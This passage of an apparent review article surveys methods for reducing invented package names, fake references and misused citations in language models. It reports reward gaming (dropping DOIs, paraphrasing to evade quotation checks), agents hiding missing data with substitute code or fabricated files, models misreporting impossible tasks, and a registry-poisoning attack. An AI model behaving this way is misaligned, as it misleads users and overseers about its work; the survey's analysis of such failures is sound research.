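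The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of answer. The share of invented packages fell from 33% to 22% when the edited models wrote install commands, but only from 26% to 23% when they wrote code. The training used lists of recommended packages, and the models improved mostly when writing such lists. Importing a package halfway through a program may depend on different parts of the model. The figure for code is rough, because the researchers relied on the unedited model to translate import names into package names.

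BOUND had little effect on coding ability, changing HumanEval scores by less than 1.5 points in either direction. Liu and colleagues, the PackMonitor group, report that full retraining harms coding ability more, though it reduced the rate of invention to as low as 2.66% for some models.

The comparisons in the BOUND paper also show that a low rate of invention can be misleading. Retraining Llama 3.1 on the same 50 prompts reduced its invented install commands to zero because it stopped naming packages at all. The share of its answers that included at least one real package fell from 66% to zero. An editing method called ROME had the same effect. The researchers noticed because they also counted the answers that contained a real package. By that measure, BOUND scored 82%, slightly above the unedited models' 80%, but only 15% without the term that reinforces real names. Spracklen and colleagues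 report no comparable count for Adaptive Unlearning.

### Poisoning the registry

Both methods treat every name in the registry as real, which leaves them open to oracle poisoning. If an attacker registers an invented name before the developers save their copy of PyPI, the name's tokens count towards $L_{\text{real}}$ instead of $L_{\text{invented}}$, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package.

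Spracklen and colleagues warn that the failure would go undetected, since the training program couldn't distinguish a malicious registration from a legitimate one. Once an attacker registers an invented name, it no longer counts as an invention, so the measured rate of invention falls even as the danger to users rises.

Spracklen and colleagues recommend auditing the saved copy of PyPI but don't explain how, and it has far too many packages to inspect them all. However, only the names that the model writes during training can affect the result, and with 20 prompts that list should be manageable. They ran no experiment with a poisoned copy, so we don't know how many bad entries it would take to do serious harm or how easily an auditor would find them. The risk also depends on how often attackers register invented names.

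BOUND counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. BOUND doesn't present this rule as a defence, but it would help against attackers who register invented names, because a name registered after the cutoff is still labelled as invented. Excluding legitimate new packages does little harm, since a model can hardly have learned about a package that didn't exist yet.

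This protection is temporary, however. Models from different companies invent some of the same names, and next year's models will probably repeat some that this year's invent. An attacker who registers a name today's models invent could have a release on PyPI well before the next models' cutoff.

### Rewarding real references

For references, Goyal used reinforcement learning. The main model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, had to write references from memory. It trained on 1,479 questions about COVID-19, writing four answers to each and learning from how each answer's score compared with the average of the four. Goyal tested it on 40 other medical questions, also with four answers to each.

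Goyal adapted the verifier from *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026), a free tool for checking references. If a reference includes a DOI, the verifier looks up the DOI in Crossref and compares the titles. If there is no DOI, or the lookup finds no record, it searches Crossref and OpenAlex by title and author and accepts a close enough match.

In a trial on 47 references, the verifier rejected about 7.7% of the real ones, typically papers with short titles, conference papers and preprints that were only on arXiv. It accepted no fakes, but it judged 35 of the 47 references to be real, so there were at most 12 fakes in the trial. With so few, a verifier that accepts one fake in five would still have a fair chance of accepting none.

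Each answer received the score

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|},$$

where $N$ is the number of references, $N_{\text{valid}}$ and $N_{\text{invalid}}$ are the numbers that passed and failed the check, $|S|$ is the number of sentences, and $k$ is the number of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references scored −1.

After training, one answer about irritable bowel syndrome had nine references, five of them real. The first part of its score is (5 − 2 × 4)/9, or −0.33. If two of its ten sentences had lacked citations, it would have lost another 0.02. The untrained model's best answer to the same question had eight references, two of them real, so the first part of its score is (2 − 2 × 6)/8, or −1.25. Goyal picked this question because its answers improved the most.

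Over all 40 questions, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% by step 750 of training, then rose to 79.7% by the end. A smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters also did best at step 750. Goyal suspects that many small updates had moved the model too far from its original state and weakened its memory of real papers, but acknowledges that the worsening after step 750 was small enough to be chance.

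Goyal chose the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions used to measure the headline gain of 8.8 percentage points, so that figure is somewhat inflated. The final checkpoint gained 5.8 points. Some improvement is very likely real, since scores rose on 30 of the 40 questions, but Goyal trained only once with each setting, and another run might have turned out differently.

The training added more real references than it removed invented ones. Across the 160 test answers, real references rose 71%, from 168 before training to 287 at the peak, while invented references fell from about 990 to about 945. The average answer therefore still had about six invented references, but it had nearly two real ones instead of one.

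Using a larger model helped about twice as much. Without special training, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama invented 68.5% of its references, presumably because it has memorized more papers. Goyal lacked the computing power to train the larger model against the verifier, so it isn't clear whether the two improvements would add together.

### Citing nothing would have scored better

Under Goyal's reward, a model scores higher by citing nothing whenever fewer than a third of its references are real. Only 14.5% of the untrained model's references were real, so the formula predicts an average reward of 3 × 0.145 − 2, or about −1.57. Goyal measured −1.56. Even the best checkpoint averaged −1.31, which is lower than a model would have scored by never citing anything.

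But the model kept citing, and its references per answer rose from 7.2 to 7.7. Something other than the −1 score for an empty list must have caused this, because at these error rates −1 was better than the score it got by citing.

The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. If all four answers to a question list about seven references, the comparison can favour the one with the fewest fakes, but it can't favour an answer with no references. A longer run, or more answers per question, might have produced an occasional answer without references, and training would then have favoured such answers. The 70-billion-parameter model starts out almost exactly at the break-even point, with 31.5% of its references real, so dropping them would raise its reward much less.

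It is debatable whether that would have been a bad outcome. The reader of a typical answer would have lost two real references and six fake ones. For a medical question, losing both seems better than keeping both, and a model that can produce few real references on a subject arguably should cite none. A heavier penalty for empty lists would have made this model keep inventing references more persistently.

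Goyal checked for several ways of gaming the reward and found none. The model didn't recycle a few safe references across questions, list the same paper more often than before or pack citations into one sentence. Another check is weaker than Goyal suggests. Before training, the answers with a positive score had only 2.5 references on average, so they scored well by citing little. At the peak, such answers had 7.5, which Goyal takes as a sign that the model now earned its score honestly. But only about 2% of answers had a positive score, so the comparison is between three answers and four. The fall in the share of answers whose references were all fake, from 39% to 28%, is more convincing because it involves dozens of answers.

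### What the model cited instead

The clearest change in the references was that fewer had DOIs, down from 54% before training to 14% at the peak. Goyal describes this as more careful citing, and a made-up DOI that leads to someone else's paper is certainly worse than none.

The verifier rejects a reference whose DOI belongs to a different paper, even if the title and authors are right, but accepts the same reference if the model leaves out the DOI. In the untrained model's answer about irritable bowel syndrome, four of the six rejected references failed because of the DOI. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model leaving wrong DOIs out of references it could already produce. Goyal doesn't report how much of the gain this explains.

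The model also cited famous sources more often. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the test answers rose from 68 to 89, and on a question about cancer the model learned to cite the landmark trials of immunotherapy. Models see famous papers often in training and remember them better, so rewarding citations to sources that exist favours famous ones. The verifier's mistakes add to this effect, because most of them involve preprints and conference papers.

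On less popular subjects, this training can make citations less relevant. One question asked how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes. The untrained model cited a study of exactly that. At the peak, the trained model instead cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which doesn't answer the question. Goyal attributes this to the reward, which depends on whether a cited work exists and not on whether it is relevant.

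That explanation is probably right but incomplete, because the score fell more on this question than on any other, and it would have risen if the famous papers had all been real. Moving towards well-known literature seems to have made the model's references here less relevant without making them more reliable. Goyal didn't measure relevance across the other questions, so this problem could be isolated or common.

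### Larger models and missing experiments

Developers of research assistants also reward models for real citations, but they mostly check the citations against documents the assistant has retrieved. In *DR Tulu* (2025), part of the reward is the share of citation labels in an answer that match a passage in the assistant's search results. An answer with five labels, one of which matches nothing, gets 0.8 for this part, and an answer with no citations gets 0. Other parts of the reward depend on whether the passages support the claims.

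*ATTRICITE* (2026) goes further by preventing the model from inventing papers. A model with 4 billion parameters reads a passage with a missing citation, searches Semantic Scholar, and must choose one of the papers it finds. Since all of these papers exist, the reward is for choosing the one the passage originally cited. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a system for writing peer reviews, adds a point if the citations in the text match the reference list and subtracts one if they don't. A wholly invented list could pass that check, so the reward has a separate part for outside evidence. The reward also penalises answers with too many citations.

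These rewards suit an assistant that always searches, but they do less for a model that answers from memory, which is where most of the inventions come from. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, tested models with search tools and found that they skipped the search on between 0.4% and 81.4% of first attempts, depending on the model. A typical answer written without a search cited seven web addresses, all of them invented, since the model had opened no pages.

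They responded by training on pairs of answers to the same request, preferring the one that began with a search. A program can easily apply this rule without a registry, but the rule teaches the model to look things up without teaching it which names are real. Thomson is a family of models from the information company Thomson Reuters, and the largest has 397 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning for the smaller Thomson model, which has 35 billion parameters, also included an automatic "validity" reward for citations. A summary table describes it only as a "hallucination check". The other four citation rewards were for format, variety, consistency and support by evidence. The validity reward is the closest published counterpart to Goyal's reward in a model of that size. Because it was used alongside other rewards, a better citation record wouldn't by itself show how much it had contributed.

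The largest models with published before-and-after results for training against a public registry have 16 billion parameters for packages and 8 billion for references. AI companies may well have trained much larger models this way without saying so. Cost kept Goyal, as well as Spracklen and colleagues, from training larger models, but it would hardly stop a company, since the final training run for the largest Thomson model cost less than $450,000 in computing.

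The package experiments are also limited to Python. Goyal cites earlier research that scored models separately for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on short factual questions, but nobody seems to have published the equivalent for references, with a sensible reward for citing nothing. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on package names makes a model invent fewer papers, or vice versa.

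Another missing experiment would help explain why models invent references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared twelve open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of training. It counted a citation as bad if it was invented or didn't support its claim. On questions about obscure but real sources, an estimated 5% of answers from models trained only to predict text contained a bad citation, compared with 57% from models that had been through all the later stages. Part of this difference arose because the text-prediction models rarely cited anything. Across all the questions, asking for at least two citations raised the estimate for models with some later training from 34% to 74%.

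Models may learn to invent references because developers reward answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi finds this plausible but unproven, because the models may simply be following instructions. The timing also gives some reason for doubt, since most of the increase came in the first of the later training stages, when a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. Naboulsi concludes that proving the explanation would require changing the reward during training. Goyal did change it, and invented references became somewhat rarer, but no matching run rewarded references for merely looking right. Goyal's result therefore shows that a lookup can reduce invented references, but not that the usual rewards cause them.

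## What running the code catches

Running code can reveal an invented package or function without a registry lookup. If a Python program imports a package that the computer doesn't have, or calls a function that the package doesn't contain, the program normally stops with an error message that names what is missing. Researchers call such errors and test results *execution feedback*. Willison's argument that inventions are the least dangerous coding errors depends on this feedback.

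But a run stops at the first failure, which may not be the invented name. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to smooth a series of numbers with a Python library called ndonnx. Its code called an "average" function that ndonnx doesn't have. An earlier line measured the length of the series in a way that ndonnx doesn't support, so the program stopped there and the error message mentioned only the length. Python would report the missing "average" function only after someone fixed the first problem and ran the program again. The second problem is easy to fix, since ndonnx has functions for adding and dividing.

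### Repairing the code after an error

A coding assistant can add the failed code and its error message to the model's prompt and ask for another attempt. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is just as likely to make the same mistake for the next user.

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tested how much the error message helps with proofs in Lean. Proofs refer to earlier theorems by name, and a proof that cites a non-existent theorem fails with the error "unknown identifier". They took problems that had been difficult for two models, gave each model four new attempts at each problem, and varied what they showed it beforehand.

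| What the model saw | Solved by Qwen3.6-27B, out of 167 | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the error | 40 | 12 |
| Its failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| The error without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |

When Qwen was given its failed proof, the correct error message more than doubled the number of problems it solved. But Qwen solved at least as many when it started afresh with neither the proof nor the message. Including a failed proof seems to lead to copying, since Qwen reproduced its own in 17% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 61%. The error message didn't help DeepSeek-Prover.

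Starting afresh may work less well for invented packages. Spracklen and colleagues found that models often repeat the same invented name in every rerun, so a model that never sees the error message could easily make the same mistake again. The message at least rules out one name, though the model may invent another.

Many missing names remain even after a model has had a chance to repair its work. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to prove theorems about software projects written in Lean and let it repair its proofs. In about half of the cases it never solved, the first error was an unknown name. Showing it the whole project instead of a selection made almost no difference. Unknown names are less common in competition mathematics, where *Compile to Compress* (2026) found that they made up 16% of a smaller model's error messages on one standard test and 6% on another. The two papers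 tested different models and counted errors differently, but models presumably know the names in a widely used mathematical library better than those in a single project.

An unknown name isn't necessarily invented. Of the 68 Qwen proofs that failed with an unknown identifier error, 48 used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version that the checker rejects. Many of those names probably came from out-of-date code, where they were correct.

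### Keeping a record of errors

Feedback from running code is especially useful for a company's private software, which models haven't seen in training. Li and colleagues built MemCoder, a system that keeps notes on past runs. After each run, a model judges which function caused any failure and writes advice on using it. MemCoder also checks the function names in the code against the library's documentation, records any that are missing, and warns the model about them in later prompts.

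They tested MemCoder on 356 tasks, using ndonnx and another recent library as stand-ins for private ones. Compared with giving models only the documentation, MemCoder raised the share of answers that ran without an error by 21 percentage points on average, and the share that passed all the tests by 18 points. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of tasks, the share that ran without an error rose from 24% to 78%, and the share that passed all the tests rose from 6% to 46%. Even then, about a third of the answers ran without an error but did the wrong thing.

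Li and colleagues report no count of invented functions, so it isn't clear how many MemCoder prevented. Removing the notes on individual functions, which include the warnings about invented names, lowered the share of the Llama model's answers that ran only from 78% to 71%. Removing the record of earlier tasks lowered it to 39%, so this model benefited mostly from seeing how it had handled similar tasks. For the larger GLM-4-Plus, the notes on functions were more important. The notes can also be wrong. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the judging model was right 87% of the time about whether a function had caused the failure.

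### Training on changed functions

Error messages can also be used as training data. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, collected 260,000 examples, each with a failed proof, its error message and a corrected version. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these examples repaired proofs better than the strongest open model they compared it with. This method teaches a model to interpret errors, whereas training it on a score from running its code rewards it for avoiding them.

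*ReCode*, a reinforcement learning method for code whose functions have changed, does neither. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, built about 2,000 examples from the release notes of Python libraries. Each example gives the model some old code and a description of the change, and asks for a new version. If $s$ is the similarity between the model's code and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, the main part of the score is

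$$R = \begin{cases} 3.5s - 1.5 & \text{if the syntax is valid} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The training doesn't run any code. Wu and colleagues want the model to switch to the new function, and they argue that passing tests is the wrong goal here because code that still uses the old function may pass.

An invented function lowers this score very little if the rest of the code matches. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a study of code migration for Android, found that code containing a hallucination could score nearly 0.96 for similarity. By ReCode's formula, a similarity of 0.96 earns 1.86 points out of 2. Requiring an exact match would penalize the invention fully, but training that way raised the final test score by only 1.1 points, compared with 7.4 for similarity. If none of a model's eight attempts matches exactly, they may all get the same score, which leaves the model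 nothing to learn from.

The final test did run the code. It started with 670 tasks, from which the researchers removed some faulty ones. The tasks were built around made-up changes to real functions, and each prompt described the change. Training raised the share of tasks that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at the first attempt from 67.3% to 78.7%. A Qwen model more than four times its size solved 75.7% without that training. The smaller model's score on ordinary programming problems fell by 2.4 points. Some of the improvement may come from inventing fewer functions, but Wu and colleagues didn't count those separately, so nobody can tell how much.

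The method also changes how the model uses documentation more than what it has memorized. The model learns to follow the prompt when it conflicts with what the model memorized, which is right if the documentation is real. The training might also make the model more likely to accept a fictional function, like those in the impossible requests that Dasu and colleagues used. The test couldn't reveal this, because every task rewards the model for accepting the change.

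### Counting invented functions

A failed test doesn't show whether the model invented something, so researchers have to count inventions separately. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When LLMs Lag Behind* for 270 real changes to Python libraries. They gave 11 models a description of each change and the documentation, and asked for a working example. About 93% of the answers used the updated function, and 66% of those ran.

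When models were told to reason first and check their own work, they nearly always used a newly added function. The paper's figures imply that they failed to do so in only about 19 of 1,067 answers. Of those failures, 63%, or about 12 answers, involved an invented function. Models also invented things inside calls to real functions. GPT-4o mini, for example, asked SciPy, a scientific library, to use a rule called "genz-malek", which doesn't exist (the real one is "genz-malik").

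*Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, a 2026 study of software for checking compliance with regulations, compared models that had learned from example answers with the same models after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, each output contained an average of 21.6 functions and classes (templates for objects in a program) that weren't in the reference answer. Afterward the average was 18.6, and the median had fallen from 15 to 14. The gain is small, and the count may include real functions that the reference answer didn't use.

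Checking names against a list of the functions in a particular version gives a cleaner count. *Hallucination Inspector* did this on 51 Android migrations and never flagged valid code. A language model judge often approved broken code and rejected good code.

### What a run misses

Python looks for a function only when it reaches the line that calls it. A call to an invented function in the part of a program that handles a rare problem, such as a damaged file, can go unnoticed until that problem occurs. Compilers for languages such as Rust check names throughout a program before it starts, so an invented function is less likely to go unnoticed.

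Running code also tests only the library versions installed on one computer. NumPy, a numerical library, added a function called "unique_values" in version 2.0. Code that calls it fails on an older installation, with the same kind of error an invented function would produce. If developers scored a model in training by running its code on old installations, they would penalise it for knowing about new functions, much as an outdated copy of PyPI penalises it for naming new packages.

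Error handling can hide a missing name. Python programmers often tell a program to try importing a fast package and use a standard one if that fails. If the fast package doesn't exist, the program still works and nobody sees an error.

Online services can also fail to flag a wrong name. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on services that return an empty result when a search uses a category they don't have. In one case, an agent tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service called the category "it". Of 94 searches that ended with no results, the agents tried another term in 11 and never found the right one. Most answers were suitably cautious, but 12% contained a made-up figure.

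For packages, the test may also come too late, because the package manager downloads a package, and its code may run, before any test starts.

### Whether rewarding code that runs teaches models to hide what is missing

Suppose a model needs a function that doesn't exist. It can report the problem, find another way to do the job, or write a substitute that runs, such as a function of the same name that always returns an empty list. If training rewards any code that runs, the substitute gets full marks and the report gets none. Testing the program's output helps, but the substitute still has a higher expected score than trying to solve the problem if it is more likely to pass the tests than the model is to find a real solution.

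*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes invention from reward hacking, or exploiting gaps in a check to get a high score. Calling a non-existent function is an invention that a proper check catches at once, and the model gains nothing from it. Replacing the function with an empty substitute could be reward hacking if the model has learned that such code passes the check.

Some evidence suggests that assistants make such substitutions. For an *IEEE Spectrum* article summarised in hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), Jamie Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix code that referred to a missing column in a table of data. No edit to the code could supply the missing data. Older versions tended to point out that the column was missing or add a check for it. Twiss complains that newer assistants more often write code that runs cleanly but gives a subtly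 wrong result. This was a small test of finished products, and it can't show which part of their training was responsible.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tested missing information more systematically. They gave agents programming tasks that depended on values stored in particular files, then removed all the values and kept the tests hidden. Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight trials, Claude Sonnet in two and Claude Haiku in one. Haiku made up the missing files in three of its eight trials. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 never reported the problem and confidently wrote wrong code. All of these models were presumably trained extensively on working code, so such training doesn't inevitably make a model hide what is missing.

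In the closest thing to a controlled experiment, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, used reinforcement learning to improve a small Qwen model's use of software tools and tested it on requests that needed a tool it didn't have, such as asking for the current time in a particular village without access to a clock. Before training, the model invented a tool or its output 35% of the time. This rose to 90% after it was trained to reason before using a tool, but only to 41% after similar training without the reasoning step.

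Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is more closely associated with the increase than reinforcement learning in general is. But the version that reasoned also improved much more at the training task, so training may simply have changed it more. Training on school mathematics without tools also raised the rate of invention. This suggests that training generally pushes models towards producing an answer, and that the effect isn't specific to running code.

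No one seems to have published an experiment that trained two copies of a model on the same coding tasks and rewarded only one for reporting a missing function. In related work, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. In tests, GPT-5 misrepresented what it had done in 17% of impossible coding tasks, compared with 47% for the earlier o3 model. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3. The two models differ in other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

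Anthropic's models have also improved, though not steadily. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 avoided inventing anything in 35% of requests that needed an unavailable tool. That rate fell to 26% for Opus 4.6, then rose to 85% for Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier models often wrote fake results as if a program had run. But these tests removed whole tools, which should be easier for a model to notice than a single missing function.

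## Whether citing only real sources makes a model honest

A model that names only real things can still make false claims about them. Honesty also requires describing sources accurately and acknowledging when the model lacks an answer. Strictly, honesty depends on whether speakers believe what they say, so a model that repeats a common mistake may not be dishonest. But a program that scores answers can only compare them with some record, so it can measure at most whether they are accurate, well supported and suitably cautious.

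*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer that cites a real source. Someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model could answer "yes" and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and sets a 30-day limit for appeals in civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the person might give up on day 31 with four weeks left to appeal.

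Taranukhin and Shwartz want tests to check whether a source "warrants" a legal claim. The source has to exist, support the claim, apply to the facts and the jurisdiction, be up to date, and carry as much legal force as the answer implies. Looking it up shows only whether it exists. They tried their labels on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so their paper doesn't show how often models make these errors.

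### Real cases with invented contents

In November 2026, Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* described a brief that a lawyer had written with the help of an AI tool in a Delaware dispute over legal fees. His opponents pointed out that it contained quotations no court had written, and he filed a corrected version the next day. According to the judge's letter (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*), the corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements.

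The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people entrusted with an organisation nearly always share its financial interests. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it is about spending company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. The lawyer insisted that his authorities were real. Brinsa agrees, but Will's letter also mentions non-existent citations, so the first version may have had both invented citations and real cases cited for principles they don't contain.

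*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, is a cleaner example. A government lawyer saved another file over his draft, used AI to catch up, and filed the result without checking it. The court examined how he used three real decisions by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. The brief attributed three quoted phrases to the first decision, which contains none of them. It cited the second for rulings about adding evidence to an agency's official record, which that decision doesn't discuss. It cited pages 295 and 296 of the third for a statement, but that decision ends on page 295.

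A lookup would confirm that all three decisions exist. The court also noted that the lawyer's legal arguments were valid, so a checker that looked only at his conclusions would have passed the brief too. The answer about the appeal deadline has the opposite fault, because it reports its source correctly but gets the law wrong for the person asking.

A quotation is a kind of existence claim, since it implies that certain words appear in a certain document. A program that has the document can search for them. If the quotation marks are removed, someone has to read the decision to check the paraphrase. Lawyers in another case made the same sort of correction, according to a law firm's account, *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties and dismissal*. A model trained against a quotation checker could also learn to paraphrase, because that would avoid the penalty whether or not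 the paraphrase was accurate. Goyal's model similarly stopped giving DOIs, which the verifier could have used to reject a reference.

### How often real sources are misused

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters on 19 October 2026. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. One filing can contain several kinds of error. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found non-existent quotations, non-existent or incorrect citations, and misrepresented authorities in a single brief. A misrepresented authority is harder to notice than a non-existent one, so the true share may well be higher.

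Tests of models often don't count it as an error when a model cites a real source for something it doesn't say. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and counted a citation as bad if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its citation. The rate of bad citations fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A real case cited for the wrong rule counted as correct, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models got better at describing cases.

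Liu and colleagues also checked 300 statements from an earlier study, which had given language models a case's citation and asked for its main holding (the rule the court decided). Only 42 were right. Liu and colleagues were collecting examples of misrepresentation, so the sample may not be typical. The error rates that Magesh and colleagues reported for legal research tools in 2025 include both wrong answers and answers that their sources didn't support, but those tools are now old.

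Demir's newer test isolates the choice between misusing a real authority and admitting that none fits. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and offers five real holdings. The model must pick the one that belongs there or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct.

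| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| Jev | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 22% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on correct answers | 38% | 7% |

Every holding the models could choose from was real, so an existence check would have passed every wrong pick. The chatbot-style models ran on their lowest reasoning settings and might do better with more time. Jev is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It was the most cautious of the finished products, but it rejected about a quarter of the holdings that fit.

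The untrained Qwen model made the fewest wrong picks because it answered "none" most of the time, which is not much evidence of honesty. Training it on 10,000 questions with known answers made it far more useful, but it also picked the wrong holding more often. We need both columns to see whether a model can recognise what it doesn't know.

Checkers can find some misuse if they can read the source. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave GPT-5 tools for searching case law. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. The correct page numbers are often available only in paid databases. Only 41% of GPT-5's flags pointed to a planted error, so using such a checker as a training signal would often penalize a model for describing a case correctly.

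### Rewarding answers that their sources support

A grounded reward gives a model points when retrieved evidence supports its answer. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) call their version Ground-GRPO in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*. The model receives a question and some documents, writes eight answers that cite the documents by number, and learns from the answers' relative scores, as Goyal's model did.

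The first stage uses 300 questions that the documents can answer. A statement earns 0.5 points if it contains the expected answer. It earns another 0.5 if the cited document supports it, and loses 0.5 if not. To check for support, the scoring uses a language model trained to classify whether one text implies another.

The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of which the documents can't answer, and adds points for refusing at the right times. An answer with one statement scores as follows, not counting the points for correct formatting.

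| Model's answer | Documents contain the answer | Documents don't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a supporting citation | 1.5 | – |
| Correct, with a wrong citation | 0.5 | – |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.85 to 1 |

When the documents contain the answer, a wrong answer scores better than a refusal. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability $q$ that the answer is there, but expects to get it wrong. Guessing scores $0.5q$ on average and refusing scores about $1-q$, so guessing is the better choice whenever $q$ is above two thirds. This reward therefore teaches a model to recognise when the documents lack an answer, but not to admit that it has failed to find one.

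The formulas have other weaknesses. They don't penalize a wrong statement by itself, so a model could add guesses to improve the chance that one contains the expected words. A false sentence can also contain those words. A refusal counts only if it closely matches a standard apology, so a model gets no refusal points for explaining which part of the question the documents do answer.

Sim and colleagues scored the results by averaging measures of correct answers, appropriate refusals and good citations. Models that reason before answering gained 11.5 points on average, compared with 7.0 for models that answer directly. On one set of questions, the refusal score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 42 to 67, and its citation score from 75 to 88.

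Some models got worse after training. The smaller Qwen3 model, when run without reasoning, fell from 62.5 to 51.3 in its score for correct answers on the same questions, and its overall score fell too. The Llama model without reasoning went from answering only 1% to 4% of questions to answering all of them, including those it should have refused, even though training rewarded refusing.

### Correcting citations one by one

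A supported statement can still be irrelevant, as when Goyal's model drifted towards famous papers. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating citations that don't support their sentence from those that are irrelevant to the question. In its example, an answer about when the United States broke away from England, one sentence cites a passage that doesn't support it, and another correctly cites an irrelevant passage about American troops in the Gulf War.

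FineRef trains a model to write a first attempt, label each citation as correct, mismatched or irrelevant, and then write a corrected answer. The model first learns this routine from examples. One program scores how well each passage supports its sentence, another judges relevance, and a stronger language model writes the correction. A correction enters the training data only if both its citations and its content improve and reach a set standard.

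Reinforcement learning then scores each step. For labelling $N$ citations, the model earns

$$R_{\text{labels}} = \frac{N_{\text{right}} - N_{\text{wrong}}}{N},$$

so three right labels out of four earn 0.5. The first attempt and the correction each earn 1 point if they meet set standards for citations and content, and lose 1 otherwise. A last reward gives 1 point if the correction is at least as good as the attempt on both counts, and takes 1 away if not.

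Peng and colleagues call that last part a reward for "gain", but a correction that copies the attempt word for word also earns the point. That makes sense if the attempt was already good. If it was bad, the model still loses points for the answer's quality, but the "gain" reward doesn't encourage it to improve the answer.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two sets of questions. CaLF is an earlier method that trains models to cite accurately. The content scores measure how much of the expected answer each response contained.

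| Model | Citations, ASQA | Content, ASQA | Citations, ELI5 | Content, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.9 | 41.3 | 46.9 | 14.2 |
| Mistral, shown examples only | 55.6 | 40.2 | 43.3 | 20.8 |
| Mistral with CaLF | 81.5 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 18.4 |
| Mistral with FineRef | 84.9 | 43.1 | 76.3 | 21.4 |

On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from the public, FineRef raised the citation score by 33 points and the content score by less than one. CaLF improved the citations nearly as much but made the content slightly worse. Training like this makes a model's answers easier to check, but readers shouldn't expect them to contain much more of the right information.

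The tests judged citations with a different program from the one used in training, so the model hadn't just learned one program's quirks. But such programs can share a weakness, because they only compare a sentence with a passage. The sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) allows 30 days" matches its source perfectly. The programs also don't check whether the passage is true, so a model can get a full score for accurately reporting a false web page. FineRef has no separate reward for admitting that the passages don't answer the question.

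### Rewarding "I don't know"

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), who aren't the group behind the Thomson models, give abstention a much larger role in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their model answers from memory, and a program then searches web pages saved for that question. Another language model compares the whole answer with the most relevant extracts. The answer scores 0 if the extracts contradict any part of it, and 1 otherwise. The extracts can't contradict "I don't know", so it scores 1, the same as a correct answer.

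If that were the whole reward, a model could get full marks by answering "I don't know" to everything. The training therefore also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal model under this arrangement would give an answer $y$ to a question $x$ with probability

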